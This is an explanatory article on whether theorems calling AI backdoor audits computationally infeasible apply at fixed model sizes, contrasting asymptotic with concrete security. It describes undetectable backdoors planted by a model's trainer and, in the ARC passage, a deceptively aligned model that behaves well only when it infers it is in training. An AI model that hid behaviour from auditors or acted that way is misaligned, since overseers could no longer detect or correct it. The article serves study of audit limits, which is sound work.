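# Asymptotic and concrete security in claims that AI audits are computationally infeasible

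## What it means to call an audit computationally infeasible

An auditor of an AI model examines it to find out whether it behaves as its maker promises. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved several theorems in which whoever produced the model, called the hider, can conceal a mechanism that no efficient auditor will find, provided that some mathematical problem is hard. Such an audit is computationally infeasible, which means that the auditor may have the evidence but would need too much computation to extract it. "Too much" has two senses. In the asymptotic sense, the computation required grows faster than every polynomial in a size parameter. In the concrete sense, auditing a particular model takes more operations than a particular auditor can perform. Most of the theorems are asymptotic, although auditors examine particular models with limited computing power.

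### The bank's problem as a test

The standard example comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that began this line of work. A bank hires an outside firm, called Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on held-out data that resemble its customers, but this check reveals little about inputs that are rare in the data. Snoogle may have kept a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, say in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier always approves it. Snoogle could then sell this service to applicants. The bank wants to know whether its model contains such a mechanism, which the literature calls a backdoor.

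To prove anything about this, Goldwasser and colleagues replace the bank's question with a test. There are two training procedures, the honest one that the bank ordered and a tampered one. The auditor receives a model from one of them and must say which. Write A for the auditor, and let the output 1 mean "tampered". The auditor's advantage is

Adv(A) = | Pr[A(tampered model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1] |,

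where the probabilities run over the randomness of training and any coins the auditor tosses. An auditor who flags every model catches all the tampered ones and still has advantage zero. An auditor who flags 60% of tampered models and 55% of honest ones has advantage 0.05, and would be right 52.5% of the time if a fair coin decided which model to hand over. (Some texts measure advantage as the excess over one half, which here gives 0.025. The factor of two makes no difference to the theorems.)

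The test gives the auditor more information than a real auditor would have. The definition covers every efficient algorithm A, including those written with full knowledge of the tampered procedure, so the auditor lacks only the secret key. A real auditor would also have to guess which method the hider had used. However, the test is narrower than the bank's question. It compares two populations of models, and undetectability is always defined relative to a named honest training algorithm. If Snoogle may choose any architecture and any procedure, the bank has no agreed honest population to compare against.

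### What the auditor sees, and what the auditor must find

A black-box auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. A white-box auditor gets the model's complete description, including its weights. *Lecture 16* (Choi and Wu, 2026), the notes of a lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, gives the white-box auditor the training data as well. The white-box guarantee in the 2022 paper holds even if the hider also reveals the random numbers used in training. A white-box auditor can run the model too, so a guarantee against white-box audits is stronger than one against black-box audits. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker kind of access, in which the auditor learns only averages such as the error rate on the data, as in the bank's accuracy check.

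Their black-box result applies to any classifier and assumes only that digital signatures are secure. Their white-box results cover two families of networks with a single hidden layer, and assume that two specific problems are hard to solve, CLWE (detecting a secret direction in noisy data) and sparse PCA (finding a sparse pattern in noise).

Telling the two models apart is a different task from finding an input on which they differ, as the black-box result shows. No efficient procedure can find such an input, even given the full description of the tampered model, yet that description may well reveal that someone has tampered with it. A bank that inspected the model could therefore learn that it contained a hidden mechanism and still be unable to trigger it.

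Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, further divides the auditor's work into detecting that a backdoor exists, eliciting one input that triggers it, reconstructing the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and removing the behaviour. Kaneko proves that if the hider's rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples, an auditor with equally many labelled examples can reconstruct a working approximation of the rule by rerunning the training. The infeasibility theorems must therefore assume a hider with more control over the model than the choice of labels. They must also specify the auditor's task, because a proof that one of these tasks is infeasible does not establish whether the others are.

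### The vocabulary of hardness

Theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the security parameter, n. This parameter sets the size of the problem and is typically the length of a secret key in bits. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most n^c steps for some constant c. With c = 3 and a 256-bit key, that limit is about 17 million steps. A running time is superpolynomial if it eventually outgrows n^c for every constant c. Trying all 2^n keys takes superpolynomial time. The function n^(log n) is also superpolynomial, though it grows far more slowly than 2^n.

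A quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every c. *Lecture 2* (Kalai, 2025), from a cryptography course at MIT, gives 2^(−n) as an example of a negligible function and 1/n² as an example of one that is not. For a polynomial-time algorithm, an event of negligible probability is effectively one that never happens. Kalai bases all these definitions on the convention that polynomial-time algorithms are feasible and everything slower is infeasible, but adds in a footnote that this notion of "feasible" is far from what is feasible in reality.

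A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. For example, multiplying two large primes is fast, but nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers the primes from their product on an ordinary computer.

Finally, a reduction is a proof that any successful auditor could be converted into a solver for the hard problem. In the black-box result, an auditor who found an input on which the two models differ would thereby have forged a digital signature.

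### The common form of the claims

With these terms the theorems take one shape:

*If no polynomial-time algorithm solves problem P with more than negligible advantage, then no polynomial-time auditor has more than negligible advantage in the distinguishing test.*

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that some polynomial-time auditor succeeds. Given a yes-or-no instance of P, the reduction builds a model in polynomial time that is tampered with if the answer is yes and honest if the answer is no. It then runs the auditor on the model and returns the auditor's answer. Any advantage the auditor has at detecting tampering is therefore an advantage at solving P, which contradicts the assumption that P is hard.

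This is why the theorems can cover audit methods that nobody has invented yet. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that spectral methods, a family of statistical detectors for backdoors, must fail on their own white-box constructions unless the methods solve a lattice problem or the planted clique problem, so nobody has to test each detector separately.

The security is conditional because nobody has proved that any suitable P is hard. Kalai explains that a proof seems out of reach because an unconditionally secure scheme of this kind would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. (In that phrase, P stands for the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.) According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022), none of the functions now in use has been proved one-way,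 and if one-way functions do not exist, then secure cryptography is impossible. Cryptographers rely instead on a record of failed attacks, which is real evidence but has misled people before. In 1868 Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) declared the Vigenère cipher unbreakable after three centuries of failed attempts, although a German infantry officer, Friedrich Kasiski, had published a way to break it five years earlier.

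In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a computer-checked proof, found by an AI model, that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was a conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic problems, and hundreds of studies relied on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the proof-checking system Lean has verified OpenAI's disproof, and the new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. The audit theorems do not depend on the hypothesis, so the disproof matters here mainly as a precedent for a hardness belief proving false after most specialists had expected it to hold.

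A conditional theorem can still be strong. The black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, and an auditor who refuted that assumption would also break most of modern cryptography. The white-box theorems need stronger assumptions, because they fail if the particular problems they rely on turn out to be easy, even if the rest of cryptography remains secure.

### How strongly the authors put it

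Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings "decisive negative results" for current forms of accountability when one party trains a model for another. They write that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible and anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk. Or Zamir, a co-author, omits those assumptions when he says in IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* that a backdoored model "could never be detected", although he goes on to leave room for arrangements in which the client need not trust a fully trained network. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* states the claim more exactly, saying that the backdoors' invisibility is as certain as the security of state-of-the-art encryption. It also describes the white-box results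 as limited to simple networks and calls extending them to networks with many trained layers the big open question.

There is also some doubt about what the white-box theorem proves can be hidden. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that, in the CLWE-based construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently outperform the key holder. Vaikuntanathan's lecture, in notes by Choi and Wu, now presents the result as being about pairs of distant inputs that receive the same output, rather than about flipped decisions. Bogdanov and colleagues still describe the construction as computationally undetectable, so that claim stands, but the bank's worry about bought loan approvals does not follow from it in the way the 2022 paper suggested. The black-box theorem seems to support the loan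 example more firmly, but it does not guarantee that an audit will fail once the bank inspects the model's internals.

### The same idea applied to reading weights

The argument is no longer made only about dishonest contractors. In an October 2025 talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, asks a general question about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks: given the weights, what can anyone learn in polynomial time that they couldn't learn by running the network? He expects that in the worst case cryptography can conceal some of a network's behaviour. Certain questions, such as whether any input makes a network output 1, are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

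Aaronson also discusses a conjecture by Paul Christiano that, like the bank's test, involves two cases. A network has 2n input bits and n numerical outputs, and either its weights are random or every input produces at least one positive output. If the signs of a random network's outputs behaved like independent coin flips, about 2^n of its inputs would make all the outputs negative, so a network with no such input would be a remarkable coincidence. Christiano conjectures that some short, quickly checkable piece of evidence would then distinguish it from a random network with, say, 99% confidence. Aaronson is sceptical, and suspects that such a network might have the property for reasons nobody could read from the weights.

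The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, applies the idea to models that nobody set out to corrupt. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers a model that behaves well in training because it infers that it is in training, and behaves badly on inputs that suggest otherwise. ARC concludes that detecting this by inspecting the model alone is "computationally infeasible under worst-case assumptions". In the worst case, an adversary has designed the model. Ordinary training has no such designer, and ARC considers it rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions. It finds a looser, accidental kind of obfuscation much more plausible. No theorem covers that kind, and an auditor who had watched the training process might have more evidence than the finished weights provide.

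Aaronson describes a benign use of hiding, in which a model could not find a secret shutdown phrase in its own weights in less than "astronomical time". That time could be stated in years or in operations, but a theorem about polynomial-time auditors does not give that figure. The bank has one model with a fixed number of inputs and weights, and could state its budget for examining it. What does a proof that the audit is computationally infeasible imply about that model and an auditor with that budget?

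## What an asymptotic result says about a model of fixed size

Taken by itself, such a proof implies nothing about the bank's one model. The reason is easiest to see when "no polynomial-time auditor has more than negligible advantage" is written out in full:

*For every polynomial-time auditor A and every constant c, there is a number n0 such that Adv(A, n) < 1/n^c for all n > n0.*

Here Adv(A, n) is the auditor's advantage in the distinguishing test when the security parameter is n. The theorem covers an infinite sequence of tests, one for each n, and the bank's model belongs to only one of them. Suppose n = 1024 for this model. The theorem bounds an auditor's advantage against it only if 1024 is greater than n0, and it guarantees that n0 exists without giving its value.

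Suppose Snoogle changed its procedure so that every tampered model with n below a trillion included a plain note admitting the tampering. Auditors would then catch every tampered model that anyone is likely to build. The theorem would still be true, because it allows n0 to be a trillion.

The number n0 also depends on the auditor. For any size N, there is an auditor who tries all 2^n keys when n is at most N and tosses a coin when n is larger. This auditor never tries more than 2^N keys. That number may be enormous, but it does not grow with n, so the auditor counts as polynomial-time. If trying every key would expose the tampering, this auditor has an advantage close to 1 at every size up to N, so its n0 is at least N. Since N can be any size, no single n0 works for all auditors.

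For every size there is thus a polynomial-time auditor who succeeds at that size, and this does not contradict the theorem. Refuting the theorem would take a single auditor and a single c for which the advantage is at least 1/n^c at infinitely many sizes. The order of the quantifiers also matters elsewhere in complexity theory. As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains, a refutation of the original exponential time hypothesis may use a different algorithm for each constant in the exponent, while refuting a "uniform" version requires one algorithm that handles every constant.

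A real audit also reverses the order of choices in the theorem, which fixes the auditor and then lets n grow. Snoogle fixes n when it delivers the model, and the auditor picks a method afterwards, possibly years later. The bank needs a statement about this n and every auditor who takes at most a stated number of steps. Cryptographers call this concrete security and usually express it in bits.

The theorem does rule out a single polynomial-time procedure that keeps detecting the tampering however large the models become. Its proof may show more than the theorem states, because a typical reduction works separately at each size. For example, it turns an auditor of models at n = 1024 into a solver for a hard problem of some related size. This applies to the bank's model, provided someone works out the sizes and running times that the asymptotic statement omits.

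### Growth rates at a single size

Even a correct statement of how fast the number of steps in an attack grows with size n does not determine the number of steps at a particular size. For example, three imaginary attacks on the same scheme might take n^10 steps (polynomial), n^(log2 n) steps (superpolynomial) and 2^(n/100) steps (exponential).

| n | n^10 | n^(log2 n) | 2^(n/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
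| 1,024 | 2^100 | 2^100 | about 2^10 |
| 4,096 | 2^120 | 2^144 | about 2^41 |
| 16,384 | 2^140 | 2^196 | about 2^164 |
| 65,536 | 2^160 | 2^256 | about 2^655 |

At n = 1024, log2 n is 10, so the polynomial n^10 attack and the n^(log2 n) attack both take 2^100 steps. A machine performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years for either. The exponential attack takes about 1,200 steps. Yet a theorist would call the scheme broken if the n^10 attack existed, and very secure if the exponential attack were the best possible.

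The exponential attack overtakes n^10 only near n = 13,750, and n^(log2 n) only near n = 20,500, because its exponent is divided by 100. An attack that took 2^(n/2) steps would also be exponential, but it would need 2^512 steps at n = 1024. The class of a growth rate therefore doesn't determine which of two attacks takes more steps at a given size.

Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When* that even if P equalled NP, the consequences for cryptography would depend on how efficiently the underlying problems could be solved. An n^10 algorithm for an NP-complete problem would prove that P equals NP, but breaking a 1,024-bit key would still be infeasible.

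### Results that changed the theory and not the practice

Several hardness beliefs were disproved in the autumn of 2026, so the argument can now be checked against real algorithms. Two of them concern everyday problems. In 3SUM, the task is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n^2 steps. In all-pairs shortest paths, the task is to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n^3 steps. For decades nobody lowered either exponent, and researchers hypothesized that nobody could.

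*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, along with several others that theorists had tied to them. Its algorithm, which Anthropic's model Claude discovered, lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

The effect is tiny at any practical size. For n = 2^40, about a trillion numbers, the new method for 3SUM divides the work by n^0.0008, or about 1.022, which saves about 2 percent. For shortest paths, the saving is about 1.4 percent. To halve the work on 3SUM, n would have to reach 2^1250, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. These figures also ignore constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". If each step of the new method took a thousand times as long as a step of the old one, the new method would be faster only above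 about n = 2^12,500. The exponents will probably improve, as the paper predicts. None of the audit theorems described above rests on either hypothesis. A theorem that did would have lost its premise, but the work needed to solve the problem at any practical size would not have changed.

The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis is more instructive, because Majdoddin (2026) has worked out its n0. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of small logical conditions, called clauses, can all hold at once. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2^n attempts. New algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic lower the exponent from n to roughly n·(log log n)/√(log n), which is smaller than any fixed fraction of n when n is large enough. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin worked out how large n must be before Anthropic's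 method beats the best older ones.

For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the answer was about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin tightened the construction and reduced this to about 2^420, which still exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate fell from 2^(2.2 trillion) variables to 2^(8.6 billion). The main version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility until the formula has at least 2^(10.9 billion) variables. Majdoddin also proves, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm in a class containing Anthropic's method as written can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, so careless constants do not explain why the sizes are so large. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told The Standard that he expected no immediate consequences for almost all people.

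A third result is more closely related to the audit theorems. One of the white-box results depends on CLWE, which is believed hard because certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are believed hard. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on lattices with a particular algebraic structure, which new encryption standards use because they are efficient. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the algorithm's running time as n^(O(log n)) when the number of structured components is fixed. That is the growth rate of the middle attack in the table above, up to a constant in the exponent, and it is far lower than cryptographers had believed possible.

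At the sizes in the standards, however, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the older ones. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the speed-up appears only at extremely large n, while the standardised schemes fix n at 256, 512 or 1024. The standards agency NIST (2026) has assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 backdoor paper, calls the attack "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The attack does not currently apply to CLWE, which lacks the algebraic structure it exploits, and Anthropic reported no improvement against unstructured lattices.

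### Results that changed the practice and not the theory

Conversely, an attack can leave an asymptotic description of a scheme's security unchanged. This happened with HAWK, a digital signature scheme that its designers had submitted to NIST for standardisation. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that takes exponential time, as the earlier attacks did. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) reports that the attack came from the company's then unreleased model Claude Mythos.

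According to Anthropic's estimates, reported by The Hacker News (2026), the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 for the smallest version, HAWK-256, which is about 67 million times less. Anthropic released working attack code for that version and two public keys that it says it had broken. For HAWK-512 the estimate fell from 2^150 to 2^108, and for HAWK-1024 from 2^288 to 2^182, and both remain impractical to attack. If a hider had relied on HAWK-256 for the signatures in the black-box result, forging a signature would have become easy for an auditor in one day, yet no asymptotic claim would have needed correcting.

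Algorithms can also perform much better than anyone can prove. The standard example in cryptography is LLL, an algorithm for finding short vectors in a lattice. It usually returns much shorter vectors than its worst-case bound guarantees. The travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of places, is similar. It is NP-complete in general, so few researchers expect a polynomial-time method for all cases. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how researchers solved it exactly for 24,978 places in Sweden, where the number of possible tours has nearly 99,000 digits. Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long in March 2003, and by June others had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528. They closed the gap in May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

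NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the map of Sweden may not be one of them. The audit theorems assume that a problem is hard on typical instances, which the hider generates at random, so an auditor cannot count on getting an easy one. LLL should worry a hider more, because it often does better than its guarantee on ordinary random lattices too. To estimate how much computation an attack would take, cryptographers run it at sizes they can manage and extrapolate, rather than relying on its proved bound alone.

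### Why theorists state results this way

Given all this, it may seem odd that theorists don't just give numbers. They have good reasons.

A number of steps means little until someone defines a step. One machine may multiply two 64-bit numbers in a single operation where another needs thousands, and taking a thousand times as many steps adds about 10 to the exponent when the count is written as a power of 2. Whether a running time is polynomial does not depend on such details, because any ordinary computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. Finer claims depend more on the machine. Alman and Vassilevska Williams have to specify a machine that handles words of about log n bits at a time, because they care about the difference between n^2 and n^1.9992. Coarser measures are less sensitive to such details. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live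 SH*, use the power index, roughly the smallest α for which a problem of length L can be solved in 2^(L^α) steps. They note that it is the same whether L counts bits or words.

An asymptotic theorem about auditors must still specify whether they may have quantum computers, because the independence does not extend to every machine that physics may allow. Anthropic's lattice attack runs in n^(O(log n)) time on a quantum computer, but the company found no improvement for classical computers against any mainstream lattice scheme.

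Asymptotic proofs are also easy to combine. If one reduction takes n^2 steps and the next takes time cubic in the length of the first one's output, the chain takes at most about n^6 steps, which is still polynomial. A negligible quantity multiplied by any polynomial is still negligible. A theorist can therefore build an audit theorem on someone else's result, for instance that CLWE is hard if certain lattice problems are, without recalculating any constants. With exact figures, the theorist would have to track the loss from each reduction, and changing one reduction would alter all the totals after it.

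Such chains can hold even if the assumption at their base fails. Brunner and colleagues show that many results built on the exponential time hypothesis still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older and weaker hypothesis from 1990. That hypothesis rules out algorithms for satisfiability that take 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for every fixed ε above zero. The loss is slight in asymptotic terms but can be large at a fixed size. For L = 1024, an ε of 0.1 reduces 2^1024 steps to 2^512, and an ε of 0.5 reduces them to 2^32, about four billion. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that a reduction built to show that one problem is hard becomes a method for solving another if the first turns out to be easy. The reduction in an audit theorem would also remain valid if its hard problem turned out to be easy, but it would not by itself give the bank a detector, because it turns auditors into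 solvers and not the other way round.

For audits, the most important argument is that a hider can make the best attack too long for the auditor to run. Suppose the auditor can run 2^100 steps. If the best attack takes superpolynomial time, the hider can raise n until the attack takes more steps than that, while the hider's own work grows only polynomially.

How much the hider must increase n depends on how fast the number of steps in the attack grows with n. To force the auditor from 2^100 steps to 2^200, the hider must double n from 10,000 to 20,000 if the attack takes 2^(n/100) steps. If the attack takes n^(log2 n) steps, n must rise from 1,024 to about 18,000. If it takes n^10 steps, n must rise from 1,024 to about a million. Even polynomial growth therefore lets the hider eventually outgrow a fixed budget. With a superpolynomial gap, the hider also stays ahead of an auditor whose budget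 grows, as long as it grows no faster than some fixed power of the hider's own budget.

HAWK is a case where the argument works. Anthropic's attack made HAWK-256 easy to break, but the same attack on HAWK-1024 still takes 2^182 operations, so a user who needs security can move to a larger size.

All of this requires that n can grow, and that n, rather than some other quantity, is what grows. CIRG points out that Anthropic's speed-up takes effect as n, the size of each structured component, grows. Two of the lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, instead reach their higher security levels by keeping n at 256 and using more components. A theorem about n tending to infinity with the number of components fixed therefore doesn't describe how these standards scale. An AI model may likewise have several quantities that could serve as n, such as the number of inputs or neurons, and a hider cannot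 always increase them, since the bank's loan form has a limited number of fields.

CIRG advises the builders of encryption systems to make each scheme quick to replace, so that they can respond to a better attack with a longer key or a different hard problem. A hider can make such a change only before delivering the model, unless the bank accepts updates. Once the bank holds a fixed copy, its n stays the same while the auditor's algorithms and hardware improve.

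## Concrete security: stating hardness in steps, success probability and bits

For a fixed n, a distinguishing test is (t, q, ε)-secure if no auditor who runs for at most t steps and makes at most q queries has an advantage above ε. If the number of queries doesn't matter, cryptographers leave out q and write (t, ε). For example, (2^80, 2^−20)-security means that an auditor who runs for at most 2^80 steps, about 10^24, has an advantage of at most about one in a million. The bank can compare that number of steps with its computing budget, but the definition doesn't limit the advantage of an auditor who runs for 2^81 steps.

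### Where the definition comes from

Concrete security in this form goes back to a 1994 conference paper, published in full as *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code* (Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway, 2000). The paper studies a method, then widely used by banks, for attaching a short tag to a message so that the receiver could check who sent it. The method uses a block cipher, which scrambles fixed-length blocks of data under a secret key. The standard cipher at the time, DES, had a 56-bit key and 64-bit blocks, so there was no n that could tend to infinity. Bellare and colleagues therefore defined an "insecurity function", which takes the attacker's resources and returns the greatest success any attacker with those resources can have. They complained that asymptotic work had often produced reductions too inefficient to be obviously useful in practice.

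They also insisted on counting t and q separately. Attackers run the t steps on their own machines, where nobody else can limit them. The system under attack has to answer the q queries, and its design may severely limit their number. The same distinction applies to audits. A bank that has a copy of its model can answer its own queries, so each one is just more computation. If the bank can reach the model only through Snoogle's website, Snoogle sets q, and the bank can't raise it by using more computers.

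Their main theorem bounds the attacker's advantage against the tagging method:

Adv(tags; t, q) ≤ Adv(cipher; t′, qm) + q²m²/2^(l−1),

where m is the number of blocks in each message, l is the length of a block in bits, and t′ is slightly more than t. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, put numbers into it for AES, the successor to DES, which has 128-bit blocks. Suppose that no attacker with 2^100 bit operations and 2^50 blocks of data has an advantage above 2^−21 against AES. The last term is then 2^100/2^127, or 2^−27, and the advantage against the tags is at most 2^−20. With the 64-bit blocks of DES, the last term would be 2^37. An advantage can never exceed 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. An asymptotic version would not distinguish these two cases.

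Bernstein and Lange describe the usual argument as having three parts: an exact definition, a theorem that relates a complicated system to a simpler one, and a conjecture about how hard the simpler one is to break. Only the theorem is proved, and the evidence for the conjecture is that attacks have failed so far. This division lets researchers concentrate their effort, because they can study AES for years but can't do the same for each of the hundreds of protocols built from it. An audit theorem similarly lets specialists study CLWE instead of attacking every model that relies on it.

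### Bits of security

Attackers can usually trade time for success probability, so a scheme satisfies many (t, ε) statements at once. Bits of security reduce them to one number,

b = log2 of the smallest t/ε that any attacker achieves.

An attacker who tries t keys against a cipher with a 128-bit key finds the right one with probability ε = t/2^128. The ratio t/ε is 2^128 whether the attacker tries one key or all of them, so the cipher has 128 bits of security if guessing is the best attack.

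The ratio t/ε gives odd results for yes-or-no tests. Bernstein and Lange describe an attacker who must tell AES under a random key from a truly random permutation. The attacker takes the outputs for the inputs 0 and 1, hashes them with MD5, which is unrelated to AES, and answers with the first bit. Because there are only 2^128 keys, that bit will by chance be 1 for slightly more or slightly fewer than half of them. The imbalance is typically about 2^63 keys, as it would be for 2^128 coin tosses, which gives an advantage of about 2^−65. The attack takes almost no time, so t/ε is about 2^65. By that measure AES would have only about 65 bits of security instead of 128, even though the attacker learns practically nothing.

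Turning an advantage of ε into a reliable answer takes about 1/ε² independent trials, which is 2^130 here. For yes-or-no tests, t/ε² is therefore a more sensible measure than t/ε.

*On the Bit Security of Cryptographic Primitives* (Micciancio and Walter, 2018) covers both cases with one definition. It agrees with the usual measure for search problems, such as finding a key, but differs for yes-or-no problems, where it lets the attacker decline to answer. An attacker who answers with probability α, and is right with probability β when answering, scores α(2β − 1)². The bits of security are log2 of the smallest ratio of t to this score across all attackers. For an auditor who always answers, 2β − 1 is the advantage ε, so the score is ε². The option to decline matters for an auditor who tries 2^40 of the 2^128 possible keys and answers only after finding the right one. This auditor hardly ever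 answers but is never wrong, and the ratio is 2^129, within one bit of the figure for trying every key.

If a problem has 128 bits of security, an attacker with 2^80 steps solves a search version with probability at most 2^−48, and has an advantage of at most 2^−24 in a yes-or-no version. The bank should still ask for t and ε separately. Amplifying a small advantage by repetition requires fresh instances, and the bank has only one model, so an auditor with an advantage of 2^−24 does almost no better than guessing. The bank would do better to choose the smallest advantage it would act on, perhaps 0.1, and ask how many steps an auditor needs to reach it.

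### How a reduction spends bits

A reduction turns an auditor with time t and success ε into a solver with time t′ and success ε′. Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017), in *Another look at tightness II*, define the tightness gap as

(t′ε)/(tε′),

which is the factor by which the solver's ratio of time to success is worse than the auditor's. A reduction is tight if the gap is 1 or close to it. A gap of 2^40 means that a problem with 128 bits of security guarantees only 88 bits against auditors.

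Many proofs lose bits because they change the honest model into the tampered model one component at a time. Suppose there are m = 2^20 components, and let a_i be the probability that the auditor answers "tampered" when the first i components have been changed. The auditor's advantage ε is a_m − a_0, which is the sum of the differences over m single steps, so the average difference per step is ε/m. The solver picks a step at random, uses its instance of the hard problem for that component, and gets an advantage of ε/2^20. An auditor with an advantage of 1/2 therefore gives a solver with an advantage of 2^−21.

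The loss is 20 bits measured by t/ε. For a yes-or-no problem, where the advantage is squared, it is 40 bits. With a 40-bit loss, a 128-bit problem guarantees only 88 bits, so the theorem no longer rules out an auditor that runs for 2^88 steps. To guarantee 128 bits, the hider needs a 168-bit problem.

Other proofs have to run the attacker twice and need both runs to succeed. If the auditor's task is to find something, such as an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, an auditor who succeeds with probability 2^−40 becomes a solver who succeeds with probability 2^−80 in twice the time. For an auditor with success probability ε, the gap is a factor of 2/ε, which is 41 bits in this example and 2 bits for an auditor who succeeds half the time. The number of bits lost therefore depends on which auditors the hider wants to exclude. The hard problem needs 169 bits to guarantee 128 bits against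 every auditor whose success probability is at least 2^−40, and 257 bits to guarantee 128 against all auditors, however unlikely they are to succeed.

The problem size needed to make up for lost bits depends on how fast the best attack's running time grows with that size. For key guessing, each lost bit requires one more bit of key. The table gives the sizes needed for a 128-bit guarantee under the three imaginary attacks used earlier.

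| Loss in the proof | Bits the problem needs | n for 2^(n/100) | n for n^(log2 n) | n for n^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 12,800 | about 2,500 | about 7,100 |
| 2^20 replacements, yes-or-no test | 168 | 16,800 | about 8,000 | about 114,000 |
| Squaring, for ε of at least 2^−40 | 169 | 16,900 | about 8,200 | about 122,000 |
| Squaring, for every ε | 257 | 25,700 | about 67,000 | about 55 million |

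The table assumes that the loss stays the same as n increases. If the number of components is n², every doubling of n adds 2 bits to the loss by the t/ε measure and 4 bits in a yes-or-no test, and the hider has to allow for these extra bits too.

Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997) note in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* that an inefficient reduction forces a designer to accept either less assurance or a longer running time. They compare several definitions of secure encryption that are all equivalent up to polynomial factors. In one, the attacker faces a single challenge, and in another, every query is a challenge. Their reduction from the first to the second loses security, and they prove that no better reduction is possible. Some losses thus reflect real differences between two tasks, so a cleverer proof would not remove them.

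A loss can also correspond to an actual weakness. *Another look at tightness* (Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar, 2012) studies message tags with many users, where the natural proof is loose, and shows that if designers ignore the loss when choosing key sizes, the scheme provides less security than they want. An attacker who will settle for breaking any one user can often test a single guess against all of them. An auditor who wants to catch Snoogle with any one of a million clients could have a similar advantage over an auditor who has only the bank's model.

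### The chain from worst-case lattice problems

The white-box theorem based on CLWE rests on a longer chain of reductions. A successful auditor gives a solver for CLWE, which can in turn give a solver for LWE, the problem of finding or detecting a secret in linear equations with small random errors. Oded Regev proved in 2005 that a solver for random LWE instances gives an algorithm for certain lattice problems that works in the worst case, on every lattice of the given dimension. So if those lattice problems are hard in the worst case, random LWE instances are hard too, at least asymptotically.

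Chatterjee and colleagues worked out what Regev's reduction loses, which according to them nobody had stated before. Suppose an algorithm receives n^c noisy equations. For a fraction 1/n^(d1) of all secrets, it can tell them from random numbers with an advantage of at least 1/n^(d2). The lattice algorithm then has to run it about

n^(11 + c + d1 + 2·d2)

times, ignoring a constant. They take n = 1024 and c = 1, and set both d1 and d2 to 12.8, because 1024^(−12.8) is 2^−128. The exponent is 50.4 and the loss is about 2^504.

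The fastest quantum algorithm in their comparison finds a shortest vector in a lattice of this dimension in about 2^293 steps. They use a quantum figure because Regev's reduction produces a quantum algorithm. The reduction therefore proves only that solving LWE takes at least 2^293/2^504 = 2^−211 steps, which is true of every algorithm.

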